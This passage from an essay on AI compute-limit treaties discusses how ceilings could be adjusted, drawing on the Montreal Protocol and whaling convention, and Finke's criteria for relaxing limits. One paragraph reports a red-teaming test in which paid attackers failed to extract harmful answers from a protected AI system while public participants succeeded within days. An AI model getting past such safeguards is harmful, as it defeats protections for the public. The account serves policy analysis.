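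The ruling is narrow. The judges interpreted the statute in a way that avoided the constitutional question. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, asked whether such decisions by treaty parties are only political commitments. The case also did not concern adjustments, which Congress had accepted in advance by defining the Protocol to include them. But Congress can limit that acceptance, as it did in 1998 when it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide no faster than the Protocol required on 21 October of that year. Later adjustments therefore could not speed up the American phase-out by themselves.

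Suppose MIRI's technical body lowered the ceiling to 5 × 10^23 FLOP while an American company was planning a run of 9 × 10^23. The government would break the treaty if it let the run go ahead, but a federal court might have no legal basis for stopping the company. Congress could reduce this risk by defining the ceiling in American law as 10^24 FLOP "or as later adjusted". The constitutional question would remain open, and it would be harder to avoid for a ban on research than for a limit on a pesticide.

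### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is that a state agrees to the procedure when it signs. This works well for the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, because every party could foresee tighter limits on the chemicals already listed. It is less convincing for MIRI's draft, which lets the technical body change which research is restricted. Nobody can know when signing what research will be restricted in ten years.

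A veto answers the objection only for the states that hold it, and giving every member a veto would make the procedure as slow as the Suppliers Group's. An opt-out is more flexible. Under the 1946 whaling convention, members can change the catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a change does not bind a state that objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales lawfully. The ban has nevertheless protected many whales from other countries' fleets. Opt-outs would weaken an AI limit more if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, because one state that kept the old ceiling could train the model that everyone else feared.

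A fixed formula seems a better answer. The treaty could lower the ceiling by a factor of three every year unless the Council agreed to stop. Each state would see the schedule before signing, and a state that wanted a looser limit could no longer get one by using its veto. The formula would not have to match actual progress exactly. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the ceiling would still loosen, but only by

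10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3-fold a year

If they improved 2.5-fold, the ceiling would become 1.2 times stricter each year. The Montreal Protocol contains schedules of this kind. It required developed countries to cut their consumption of the main ozone-depleting gases to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996.

A formula can only change a number that the treaty already contains. If the parties want to restrict something new, such as the computation used to run models, they should probably follow the Montreal Protocol's rule for new chemicals and require ratification. Ratification would be slow, but a state that has accepted a limit on training has not agreed to restrict its use of existing models.

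Another answer is to give the agreement an expiry date, so that each renewal requires fresh consent. Any state whose consent is needed can then demand concessions, and the agreement may end if the parties cannot settle on terms.

### When to relax a limit

The parties may also want to raise a limit, for instance if researchers learn to build powerful AI safely. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none gave specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The treaties mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

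Finke therefore compares possible "relaxation conditions", which would have to be met before the parties raised a compute ceiling. Finke judges each condition by four criteria: how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke gives accuracy the most weight.

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it scores low on accuracy because the danger may be just as great when the date arrives. Developers who expected the limit to end could also spend its last months preparing to expand.

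The parties could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents before relaxing the limit. However, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record under the restrictions would not show that larger models were safe.

Another condition is the creation of a single global AI project, which could slow down when necessary because it would have no competitors. But if the project needed a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

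The only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy is progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too early.

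Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing a compute limit, so Finke recommends a limit that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A longer notice period might leave the parties unable to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

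Finke's plan has two weaknesses. First, if the ceiling stayed at the same number for five years while algorithms improved threefold a year, it would loosen 243-fold in practice before the parties had agreed on any condition for relaxing it. The plan would therefore need a falling ceiling or effective limits on research. Second, a state that wanted the limit to end could refuse both the proposed conditions and the extension, and the limit would lapse. MIRI's draft has no end date, so a deadlock would leave its limits in force. If the danger is serious enough to justify a ceiling, the agreement should continue until the parties agree to end it.
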